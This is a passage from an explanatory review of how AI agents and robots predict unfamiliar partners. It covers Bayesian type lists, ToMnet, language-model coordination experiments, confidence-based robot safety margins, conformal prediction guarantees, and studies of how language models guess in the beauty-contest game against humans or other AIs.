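An agent with several partners can also miss a connection between them. Suppose one of two partners always plays A while the other plays B, and they swap roles at random. If the agent keeps separate beliefs about each partner, it assigns a probability of 25% to each of the four combinations of types, including the two that never occur. Keeping beliefs about whole combinations solves this, but with three partners and ten types each, the agent has to track 1,000 combinations instead of 30 separate types.

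### A partner missing from the list

Now suppose the partner in the kitchen alternates between cooking and serving, starting with cooking, whatever the agent does. None of the three listed types does this. In every pair of rounds the partner cooks once and serves once, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under "cook", the same under "server", and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under "improviser". The odds of "improviser" against each of the other types therefore grow by a factor of about 2.7 every two rounds.

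| Rounds observed | Cook | Server | Improviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 21% | 21% | 57% |
| 4 | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.5% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.99% |

The agent becomes almost certain of a wrong type. It always considers cooking more likely than serving, so it serves in every round and earns a point in half of them. An agent that recognised the pattern could earn a point every time.

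The 99.99% means only that the improviser explains the record far better than the cook or the server does. Albrecht and colleagues write that such beliefs "are no measure of truth". A partner who chose at random, cooking 60% of the time, would switch jobs about nine times in 20 rounds. This partner switched at all 19 chances, which a random partner would do in about one of every 800,000 games of that length.

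### Finishing the task anyway

An agent can still succeed when none of the types on its list matches its partner. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the agent has to choose the same side as its partner once, and the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent's list contains a type that always goes right and a type that repeats left, right, right. Each type's predictions are wrong about half the time, but both types correctly predict "right" in the second round, so the agent finishes the task by then.

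If the list instead contains only a type that alternates starting with right, the agent chooses the wrong side in every round and never finishes the task. Albrecht and colleagues call a list *critical* if it can leave an agent stuck in this way, still believing that its actions can complete the task when only different actions would. One remedy is to add to the list a method that learns a model of the partner from scratch. As the model improves, the agent gives it more weight and starts choosing actions that can complete the task.

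The analysis compares the agent with an ideal one that always knows its partners' types. The agent has the same chance of finishing as the ideal agent if the list is not critical, the agent cares only about finishing and not about speed, and it chooses only actions that the ideal agent might also have chosen. A wrong type therefore matters only if it leads to a wrong decision. A designer can use this analysis to check a list in advance, but only against partners whose true types the designer already knows.

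### Testing whether a type fits

During play, the agent doesn't know the true type, so Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test. It works as follows:

1. At each step, the agent uses a hypothesised type to generate an action that the partner might have taken, given everything that had happened so far. This builds up an artificial record alongside the real one.
2. One or more scoring formulas measure how well each record fits the type, and the agent calculates the difference between the two scores.
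3. The agent generates more artificial records, typically 50, to learn how large the difference tends to be when the type is correct.
4. If the real difference would be very unusual for a correct type (a p-value below 0.01), the agent rejects the type.

The same test works on the agent's whole set of beliefs, because a weighted mixture of types also gives a probability for every action. An agent that keeps rejecting its hypotheses can try another list of types or switch to a strategy that makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be.

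In simulations with partners that followed random sequences of action probabilities, the test made the right decision nearly 100% of the time with most scoring formulas. It was bad at catching wrong types when its only formula compared how often each action occurred overall. In the kitchen example, the turn-taking partner cooked in 10 of 20 rounds, and an improviser would be expected to cook in 12, so the difference would not look suspicious. A formula that counted switches would immediately show that the partner was not an improviser, but the designer has to think of including it.

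The test was also less reliable with partners that reacted to the agent. It usually accepted correct types, but it often failed to reject wrong ones. If two types differ only in how they respond to a move the agent never makes, the record contains no evidence to distinguish them. Accuracy improved considerably when the agent acted at random, because its moves revealed more of the partner's behaviour. Random moves are harmless in a matrix game, but it would be dangerous for a car to swerve at random to learn how a cyclist reacts.

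### A prior learned from a population

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) replaced the list with ToMnet, a neural network that learned what to expect from a population of simulated agents. The agents moved around small grids with walls and coloured objects. In each training exercise, ToMnet was given some past behaviour of one unlabelled agent and predicted what that agent would do in a new grid.

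ToMnet has three parts. A *character net* summarises what is distinctive about an agent's past episodes in a short list of numbers. A *mental state net* combines this summary with what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A *prediction net* uses the outputs of both nets and the current situation to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. The network's learned weights capture what the training agents have in common, so they act as the category-based prior. The numbers from the first two nets add evidence about the individual agent.

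The simplest experiment tested what happens when the population changes. Each agent had fixed probabilities of moving in each of four directions or staying put. In one "species", nearly every agent strongly favoured one action, while agents in another spread their choices more evenly. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained separate networks on 1,000 agents from each species and found that the networks' predictions came close to those of Bayes' rule.

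In this setting, Bayes' rule gives the same answer as the actuaries' weighting rule, with a category average of 20% for each action. The constant k is 0.05 for the species with strong favourites and 15 for the more random one. After one observed step to the left, the correct probability of another is 96% for the first species and 25% for the second. After five observed steps, all to the left, it is 99% and 40%.

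Each network predicted new agents better when they came from the species it was trained on. A network trained on random agents learns to treat one step as weak evidence, so it is too slow to recognise an agent with a fixed habit, an error called false uniformity. A network trained on agents with strong preferences makes the opposite error and mistakes a chance step for a habit.

A network trained on both species learned to adjust its predictions to whichever one it was observing. A few observations can be enough, because five identical steps in a row are about 100 times as likely from the species that strongly favours certain steps as from the other.

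Another experiment used agents with goals. Most had a favourite object, but 20% were penalised so heavily for moving that they generally went to the nearest one. ToMnet learned to tell when an agent's behaviour revealed a preference. If an agent had once passed nearer objects to reach a distant orange one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere. If an agent had taken a green object by a short route, ToMnet predicted that it would next take whatever was close.

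One species of agent consisted of neural networks that could see their surroundings but had no memory. ToMnet also sorted these agents into two groups, which turned out to follow walls by the left-hand rule and the right-hand rule. Its designers had not known about this distinction, and a researcher writing a list of types by hand would have left it out.

ToMnet could also distinguish the information it had from what an agent could have seen. When objects swapped places outside an agent's view, ToMnet predicted that the agent would still head for the old location, even if the training data contained no swaps.

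These results come from small grids that ToMnet observed in full, and it predicted what agents would do but did not act alongside them. Apart from the cross-species test, the agents it was tested on were mostly new members of familiar species. When the prior is learned, the designer doesn't have to write a list of agent types, but the kinds of agent the system can readily recognise then depend on the training population.

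### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Many current methods derive from the list of types and the learned population. *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses a language model to classify partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The model reads a short record of a partner's behaviour and chooses a type using a written guide and stored examples. The examples made its adaptation more reliable. The language model brings broader knowledge to the task, but it still has to choose from a set of partner types.

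Other work changes the prior or the assumptions behind it. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) trains an agent against the mix of partners that is hardest for it, instead of assuming how common each type will be. This improved the agent's worst-case performance in simulated cooking tasks. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) drops the assumption that all agents share the same goal, so the agent must also decide whether to pursue a goal with a partner or alone.

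A partner's depth of reasoning can also matter. If two people meet in a corridor and each expects the other to keep walking straight, both may step to the same side. But if one of them expects the other to step aside, that person can walk straight on. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that mismatched depths significantly affected coordination between language-model agents, and presents an agent that adjusts its depth to its partner's during play.

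*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (October 2025) still called coordination with unfamiliar teammates a "critical and unsolved challenge". Two papers from November 2026 show why it is difficult and how much progress researchers have made.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in very simple games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob by switching a light on or leaving it off. Bob wins 10 points for the pair if he guesses the animal and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so Bob can see the animal. Without an agreed code, using the light earns the pair 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

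Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that any code would be arbitrary but decided that "on" usually means cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally means dog. Each assumed that its partner shared its idea of what was natural. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and it always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw.

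A short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall consistently, but it also stopped them from forming a convention in games where they had time to do so. More capable models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a different procedure. A language model had up to two hours to write a program that would play the game, test it against copies of itself and revise it. The finished program then played, without the model's help, with programs written in separate sessions. In one Overcooked layout where partners have to form a convention during play, agents trained by conventional self-play scored 194 points with their own copies and −30 with separately trained partners. Programs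 by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with their own copies and 218 with separately written partners.

Some of these programs model the partner, signal a convention, detect when the partner departs from it and then try to establish a new one. This is a practical answer to the missing-type problem because a program can respond to a poor fit without having the right type in advance. The programs also worked with those written by other companies' models, but Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge the models shared from training may have helped, in which case the partners were partly familiar. Weaker models also did worse.

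Partners modelled on people were a harder test. Chirra and colleagues used two kinds in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. One kind learned from records of human games. The other, Will-Hanabi, follows conventions that human players use. The table gives average scores out of 25. Off-belief learning is an earlier method that interprets a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, and the hybrid is a neural network trained partly to imitate a program written by GPT-6 Astra.

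| Player | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid, given the conventions | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning and Fable did almost equally well with the first kind of partner, but very differently with the second. A good score with one "human-like" partner is therefore weak evidence of how a program will do with another. Giving Fable the written conventions helped it a lot with the partner that followed them, but slightly lowered its average score with the bots that had learned from human games. Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with human players, and they caution against treating the results as evidence that the programs can coordinate safely or effectively with people.

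## Robots that measure how well their model fits the person nearby

A robot that misjudges what a person will do can injure them, and it may have only a second or two to notice the mistake. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for a small drone flying through a room where someone is walking. The drone predicts the person's path with a simple model and constantly measures how well the model fits. When the fit is poor, the drone becomes less certain about where the person will go and leaves more room.

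### The noisily rational model

The model assumes that the person wants to reach a certain spot by the shortest route. Real people don't walk in perfectly straight lines, so the model gives every possible step some probability and favours the better ones:

P(step) ∝ exp(β × value of the step to the person)

A step's value is the negative of the total distance the person would walk if they began with that step, so longer routes have lower values. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the person prefers better steps. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to take the best step.

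Suppose someone is walking towards a distant door in steps of one metre and can step forwards, left, right or back. A step to either side makes the journey about one metre longer, and a step back makes it two metres longer. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| β | Forwards | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 1 | 53% | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.005% | 0.005% | almost 0% |

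Fisac and colleagues call β *model confidence*, rather than the traditional *rationality coefficient*, because they treat it as a description of the model, not the person. Someone who walks around a puddle is behaving sensibly, but their steps look irrational under a drone's model if its map doesn't include the puddle.

### How the drone updates its confidence

The drone treats about ten values of β as a list of types and revises their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each movement. In an example with only two values, 0.05 and 10, that start out equally likely, five steps forwards raise the probability that β is 10 to 99.9%. The predicted probability of a sixth step forwards is then also 99.9%. If the person steps left instead, the probability that β is 10 falls to 13%, because that step is about 5,500 times as likely if β is 0.05. The predicted probability that the next step will be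 forwards falls to 36%.

This widens the safety margin because the drone rejects any route where the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any point. Before the person stepped left, the chance that they would next step right was about 0.04%, so the drone could fly through that space. Afterwards the chance was 22%, so the drone had to stay out.

The low values of β act as a catch-all type for a person who might do anything, and this type is on the list from the start. The tests for a missing type in game-playing agents reject a type that fits badly, whereas the drone keeps its model and relies on it less. The drone also slowly returns its belief about β towards equal probabilities, so the person's recent movements count for more than old ones.

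The drone estimates a route's collision risk as the highest chance of a collision at any single moment, so the chance of a collision over the whole route can exceed the 1% limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic, but they expect frequent replanning to reduce the risk.

### The coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups, then replayed the walks in a simulation with a drone. They compared the updated β with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10.

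| What the person did | Closest distance to the drone | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a goal the drone knew about | Similar for all three methods | Similar for all three methods |
| Walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map | Updated β generally kept the drone further away than either fixed value | Shortest with updated β |
| Visited two known goals, then went to an unknown one | Similar for all three methods | Several seconds shorter with updated β |

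In the coffee-spill test, the drone with a β of 10 came too close because it kept predicting that the person would walk straight ahead. More surprisingly, the drone with a β of 0.05 also came closer than the one that updated its confidence. One likely reason is that random steps mostly cancel out. In the example with the door, a model with a β of 0.05 predicts that ten one-metre steps will take the person only 25 cm closer to the door on average. A drone that always predicts near-random movement can therefore badly underestimate how far someone will walk.

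The recorded people could not react to the simulated drone, and the model also assumes that people do not react. The team also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

The method detects that the person does not fit the model, but it does not learn what the person wants. In the example, after the person takes one step to the left, the drone assigns a 22% probability to both another step left and a step right. It has not inferred that there is something on the floor, so it becomes cautious in every direction. If the designers give it a list of possible goals, it can infer which one the person is heading for. If the person's goal is not on the list, the method only becomes less confident. The same would happen with someone crossing a road if the model did not include crossing as a goal, as in the Tempe crash. Fisac and colleagues suggest treating low confidence as a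 signal that the model needs re-estimating.

### When none of the listed goals fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to a robot arm that learns what people want from how they move it. The robot keeps a probability for every combination of a goal and a value of β. If only low values of β are plausible for each goal, then probably none of the goals explains what the person is doing.

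Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop. The robot's list of things people might care about included the cup's distance from the laptop and from the table. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every goal. A robot with a fixed β would have had to choose the goal that fit best, even though none fit well.

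Two further tests were less successful. From a different starting position, some of the routes that kept the cup away from the person also happened to avoid the laptop. After one such demonstration, the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop. In the other test, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal that was on the robot's list. Most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula predicted that they would lower it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot identified the goal clearly only after combining all twelve. The robot's confidence does not always show whether the person's goal is on its list.

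In a separate study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. When the robot's model left out the feature they were correcting, estimating β reduced the harm from learning the wrong thing. For example, a robot that modeled only distance from the table could misread attempts to keep the cup upright as a preference for a different height. With an estimated β, it largely ignored those pushes, though it still did not learn to keep the cup upright. When the model did include the feature, the robot performed about equally well with or without estimating β.

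### Cars and crowded rooms

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) adapts the method to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how road users will move. The network predicts the most likely movement and a spread around it. When a driver does something the network gave a low probability, the method widens the spread.

They tested it on two scenes with a simulated car travelling at 21 metres per second (76 km/h). In one, another driver began a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With the confidence measure, the car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped in time. Without it, the car detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. In the other scene, a driver went past a stop sign too early. The network had predicted that this driver would wait, because the cars nearby were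 waiting. The car detected the danger at 48 metres with the confidence measure and at 6 metres without it, which was again too late.

Nakamura and Bansal chose both scenes because such behaviour was rare in the network's data, and they adjusted the minimum confidence by hand for these scenes. The results show that the method can prevent a crash, but not how often it would make a car brake unnecessarily.

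Another approach, described in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), relies less on exact probabilities. It discards very unlikely movements, treats all the others as equally possible, and has the robot avoid everywhere those movements could lead. In one test, the robot's model had two possible goals for the person, who walked straight between them. The method makes the robot less sensitive to a wrong prior, without forcing it to avoid every place the person could physically reach.

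Lu, Bui and colleagues made the original method much faster by running it on a graphics processor, where it produced about 125 predictions a second for one person (*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, 2026). Their wheeled robot moved among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. Earlier demonstrations had involved at most two people and slow robots.

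When more people were present, the uncertain predictions filled most of the free space, so the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected standing still. This freed up space but left a small gap in the types the model covers, because it no longer allows for someone who is standing still and suddenly sets off at speed. The robot still had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. They also observed that people often changed course in response to the robot, which the model doesn't account for.

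*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) addresses part of that omission. Its robot infers from a person's movements whether they are "concerned" about the danger or "unconcerned", meaning unaware of the robot or unwilling to help avoid a collision. The robot can then stop relying on an unconcerned person to move aside. These two types give the robot more specific information than a low β does.

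### A margin that works for 95% of people

None of these methods guarantees how often the person will end up where the robot predicts. Conformal prediction does, by setting the margin from the predictor's past errors. The version that Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe works as follows:

1. The designers train a predictor, then test it on people who were not in the training data. Suppose they record 99 people and measure how far each was from the predicted position one second later.
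2. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 60 cm.
3. From then on, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 60 cm around each predicted position and stays out of it.

If the next person comes from the same population as the 99, the predictor's error for that person is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th in the combined list. The person therefore has at least a 95% chance of ending up inside the circle. This is true however bad the predictor is, although a bad predictor needs a larger circle.

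The 95% is an average over everyone the robot meets. Suppose it meets 10,000 people in a hospital corridor, and the 300 who use wheelchairs always end up outside the circle. If the robot is also wrong about 200 of the other 9,700, it covers 97.9% of that larger group and 95% of everyone. The guarantee holds, even though wheelchair users are 3% of the people and account for 60% of the errors.

Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the guarantee also averages over the people recorded in the first step. If those people are unusual, the margin can be wrong for most people who come later.

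### Why a guarantee for every individual is impossible

A stronger guarantee would give each person a 95% chance of being inside the circle, whatever their age, speed or way of moving. Barber and colleagues explain that earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman ruled this out. Characteristics such as walking speed vary continuously, so no one in the data matches a new person exactly. Unless the designers assume that similar people behave similarly, the data place no limit on what this person might do. Any prediction that is sure to meet the guarantee must then be infinitely wide on average, which makes it useless.

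Barber and colleagues then asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to use a margin that covers 99.5% of people overall. Even if all the errors fell on a single group with 10% of the people, they would affect only 5% of that group (0.5% ÷ 10%). The paper's main theorem shows that, without further assumptions, no method can do essentially better than this.

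Protecting every group of 3% in this way requires 99.85% coverage overall. The designers then need recordings of at least 666 people, because with fewer the recipe gives an infinitely large circle. Ordinary 95% coverage requires only 19. With exactly 666, the radius is the largest error among them, so one very unusual person can determine the margin around everybody.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

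The theorem applies to guarantees that must hold for every possible group above a certain size, including groups that nobody has thought of. Designers can do much better by choosing the groups in advance. The simplest way is to follow the recipe separately for each group, so that wheelchair users get a circle based on the model's errors in predicting other wheelchair users. This requires at least 19 recordings of wheelchair users. If they make up 3% of the people in the corridor, the designers would need to record about 630 people to get that many, unless they recruited wheelchair users specifically.

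Separate calibration doesn't work directly when groups overlap, as "wheelchair users" and "children" do. Barber and colleagues calculate a margin for each group a person belongs to and use the largest. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) developed a randomized method that gives exactly 95% coverage for every listed group, even when groups overlap. A version without randomness never falls below 95% but can be too cautious, especially for small groups. With ten groups and 9,999 recorded people, its coverage could be as high as 98.3% for a group that makes up 3% of people, but no higher than about 95.3% for one that makes up 30%.

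These figures still average over the people who happen to be in the recordings. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a guarantee for the particular recordings the designers have, but it allows coverage to fall somewhat short of 95%. The allowed shortfall is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so it is ten times as large for a group of 3% as for a group of 30%. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends group guarantees to partial membership, which could help when a robot assigns only a 70% probability to someone using a wheelchair.

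Group guarantees have the same weakness as the overall guarantee, on a smaller scale. If 3% of wheelchair users push themselves backwards with their feet, the robot can be wrong about all of them and still meet its 95% guarantee for wheelchair users. The designers can add them as another group, but only if they know such people exist and have enough recordings of them.

The assumption that the next person resembles those in the recordings also fails in crowds. *CoCoNav* (2026) points out that prediction errors can change with the surrounding scene, so its robot recalibrates its margins as it moves. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) also adapts the shape of the margin. Earlier methods of this kind used circles, but an ellipse may fit better because errors can be larger in one direction than another.

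Recalibration helps most when an atypical person stays nearby long enough for the robot to adjust. If the robot uses one margin for everyone and the person soon leaves, the wider margin mainly benefits whoever comes next. A 95% success rate over an hour also allows three minutes of wrong predictions, all of which could occur while the same person is passing.

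## Language models told only that the other players are humans or AIs

If a language model plays one round of a game and is told only whether its opponents are humans or AIs, it has to base its prediction of what they will do on that label. It can't correct its first guess by watching them, as a robot can when it sees a person move. Such experiments come close to measuring a category-based prior directly.

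### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Many of these experiments use the beauty contest game, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick.

A player's best guess depends on how far the others think ahead:

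- Level 0 players guess at random, so their average is about 50.
- A level 1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33.
- A level 2 player expects the others to guess 33 and guesses 22.
- A level 3 player expects the others to guess 22 and guesses 15.

Each further step lowers the guess by a third, so the guesses approach 0. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, which means that if everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing only their own guess.

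People usually stop after one or two steps of reasoning. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports an average guess of 36.56, close to the average in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment. An earlier study with the same method found a higher average, 43.93, probably because it recruited different people.

A player who guesses 0 against people like these will normally lose. If nine of ten players guess 50 and the tenth guesses 0, the average is 45 and the target is 30. The nine miss the target by 20, while the tenth misses it by 30. A guess of 32 would have been almost exactly right. Guessing 0 makes sense only for a player who expects most of the others to guess very low too.

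In a large group, a guess therefore shows roughly what average a player expects, if the player is trying to win. A guess of 20 fits an expected average of 30, and a guess of 0 fits an expected average of 0.

### Twenty for humans, zero for AIs

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three prompts described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for a total of 4,200 answers. The guesses of 21 models clearly depended on whether the opponents were humans or AIs. The table gives median guesses for these 21 and for two of the other seven.

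| Models | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 models that distinguished humans from AIs | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 of these, which went straight to 0 | 12.5 to 22 | 0 | 0 |
| The other nine of these | 14.9 to 22 | 1 to 15 | 0 to 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The typical guess against humans was sensible. Two-thirds of the average in Nagel's experiment is about 24, so a guess of 20 only slightly overestimates people's strategic reasoning. The guess against AIs is harder to judge because the best guess depends on which AIs are playing.

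### Self-awareness or a belief about a category

Kim interprets the results as a sign of self-awareness, by which he means a capacity that shows in behaviour, not conscious experience. He argues that a model must reason about its own reasoning to adjust when it learns that its opponents are like itself. He also finds a ranking in the guesses, with the model itself as the most rational player, then other AIs, then humans. In support of this, 20 of the 21 models guessed lower on average against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models".

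A simpler explanation is that the models associate "AI" with strict logic and "human" with limited reasoning. A model could make this association without any self-knowledge, just as a person who isn't a chess master can believe that chess masters plan far ahead.

Kim's paper also makes this distinction, describing the gap between humans and AIs as "a general stereotype" and treating the additional effect of "like you" as the sign of self-modelling. By that standard, most of the effect is a stereotype. Changing "humans" to "other AI models" lowered the 21 models' median guesses by 15.6 points on average, and adding "like you" lowered them by another 1.15.

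This comparison is a little unfair to Kim, because 12 of the models had already reached 0 and could not go lower. Among the nine that could, the average drops were 9.7 and 2.7 points. The words "like you" therefore had an effect, but Kim's definition of self-awareness didn't require one. A model that gave the same guess for both AI prompts still qualified if it guessed higher against humans.

Even the smaller drop can be explained without self-knowledge. "Like you" may suggest to a recent model that its opponents are recent and capable too. The exact wording of the prompts is also unclear. The prompts quoted in the paper's methods section do not include the word "advanced", but the results section describes the opponents as "advanced AI models". If the models did see that word, it could have lowered their guesses.

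The experiment shows that the labels affected the guesses, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. It cannot show whether a model that guesses 0 has predicted its opponents' behaviour or only reproduced the textbook solution. A better test of self-knowledge would have a model predict what number its copies will choose, then compare the prediction with their choices. It would also need a game in which the accurate answer differs from the textbook one.

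The models had no real opponents, no prize and no chance to learn from a result. The prompts also left out the number of players, which affects whether 0 is a good guess. If all the opponents choose the same number above 0, a guess of 0 wins against one or two opponents, ties against three and loses against four or more.

### AI models that do not guess zero

Kim's data also show how much AI models differ from one another. When the 28 models were told that they were playing other AI models, their median guesses ranged from 0 to 50. If they had all played one another with these guesses, the average would have been 7.8 and the target 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5, and the 13 models that guessed 0 would have lost.

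Three models account for almost half of the total: GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50, Claude 3 Haiku 33 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 22. A prediction that AIs guess 0 is therefore right about nearly half of the group but still leads to a losing guess, which is an example of false uniformity. The error would be even larger against nine copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which would all guess 50 and make the target 30, as in the earlier example.

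A player that knows how GPT-3.5 Turbo behaves can predict another player much better when told it is "GPT-3.5 Turbo" than when told it is an "AI model". A more specific label would also help with people, since "human" covers both first-year students and game theorists.

### Students, game theorists and angry people

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested how five models respond to more specific labels for people. They took 16 set-ups from earlier experiments with people, described the opponents to each model, and collected 50 answers per model for each set-up. The table covers three groups in games with 18 players. The third column is approximately the winning target, because the model's own guess is only one of 18.

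| Opponents | People's average guess | Two-thirds of it | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates from various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

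All five models guessed lower against the conference audience than against the economics students, so the labels affected their guesses. Alekseenko and colleagues found that the models usually guessed lower than the human average, and concluded that models consider their opponents more sophisticated than human players do.

A guess below the average does not mean a model expected too much of people, because a good player should guess below it. All five models guessed below the target against the mixed undergraduates, but only Llama did against the economics students. Against the conference audience, Gemini and Llama guessed below the target, while the other three guessed above it and so expected too little of the game theorists. Llama overestimated people every time, but the evidence that the other models overestimate people is mixed.

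News coverage made two claims that the study does not establish, because the models never played against anyone. According to HSE University's press release, which a Shanghai university reprinted as *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Study* (2026), the models often play "too smart" and lose. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models often outperform people.

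The study is relevant to the question of self-awareness. When the target was two-thirds of the average, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 against people with high scores on a test of reflective thinking, and 24.9 against people with low scores. In Kim's experiment, the same model guessed 21 against humans and 0 against AIs. The label "reflective people" therefore had much the same effect as "AI", which fits the idea that the model responds to how clever a category sounds. However, the prompts told the models that they had the same skills and intelligence as their opponents, so a model may have been acting as a clever person as well as predicting one.

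Some labels changed the models' guesses in ways that the human data do not support. An earlier experiment found no evidence that sadness makes people play worse, but four of the five models guessed higher when told that their opponents were sad. Claude's average guess, for example, rose from 9.8 to 15.3.

The wording of the game could matter as much as the label. When Alekseenko and colleagues presented it as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot, GPT-4o's average guess against the conference audience fell from 20.5 to 7.6. Kim's results also warrant caution because he used only one basic wording.

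With two players, there is no need to predict the opponent's guess. Two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower of two numbers, so 0 can never lose. None of the models' explanations identified this. The models tried to predict their opponent instead, and their average guesses in the two-player games ranged from 0.9 to 26.

### Predicting which gamble people will choose

The assumption that people are highly rational also appears outside the guessing game. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five models to predict people's choices between two gambles. They compared the predictions with real choices in 9,831 problems, and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (average payoff over many tries).

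When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the expected-value rule, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When GPT-4o had to choose as if it were a participant, its choices correlated with the rule almost as strongly (0.90) as its predictions had.

In all four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, reasoning raised the correlation between the models' predictions and people's real choices. In three of the four, it also increased the average squared error, probably because the models began to give the same prediction for everyone. Suppose people can choose between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a model that relies on expected value predicts that everyone will take it. If 40% of people prefer the certain $5, the model is right about which option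 is more popular but wrong about those 40%.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices. The model could therefore predict less rational behaviour, but the label "human" did not lead it to do so.

One possible cause is that much of the training text was edited, which removes mistakes and makes people seem more logical than they are. People similarly overestimate how logical others are. In another test, models and people inferred what someone liked from what that person had chosen, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Someone who judges a model's predictions by whether they seem human may therefore miss the error because they make it too.

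These models date from 2024, but newer ones still have trouble predicting people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) entered models in the two-thirds game against recorded human players and told the models the group's average from each earlier round. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, each winning 17% of the time, which is what an average player would win in a group of six.

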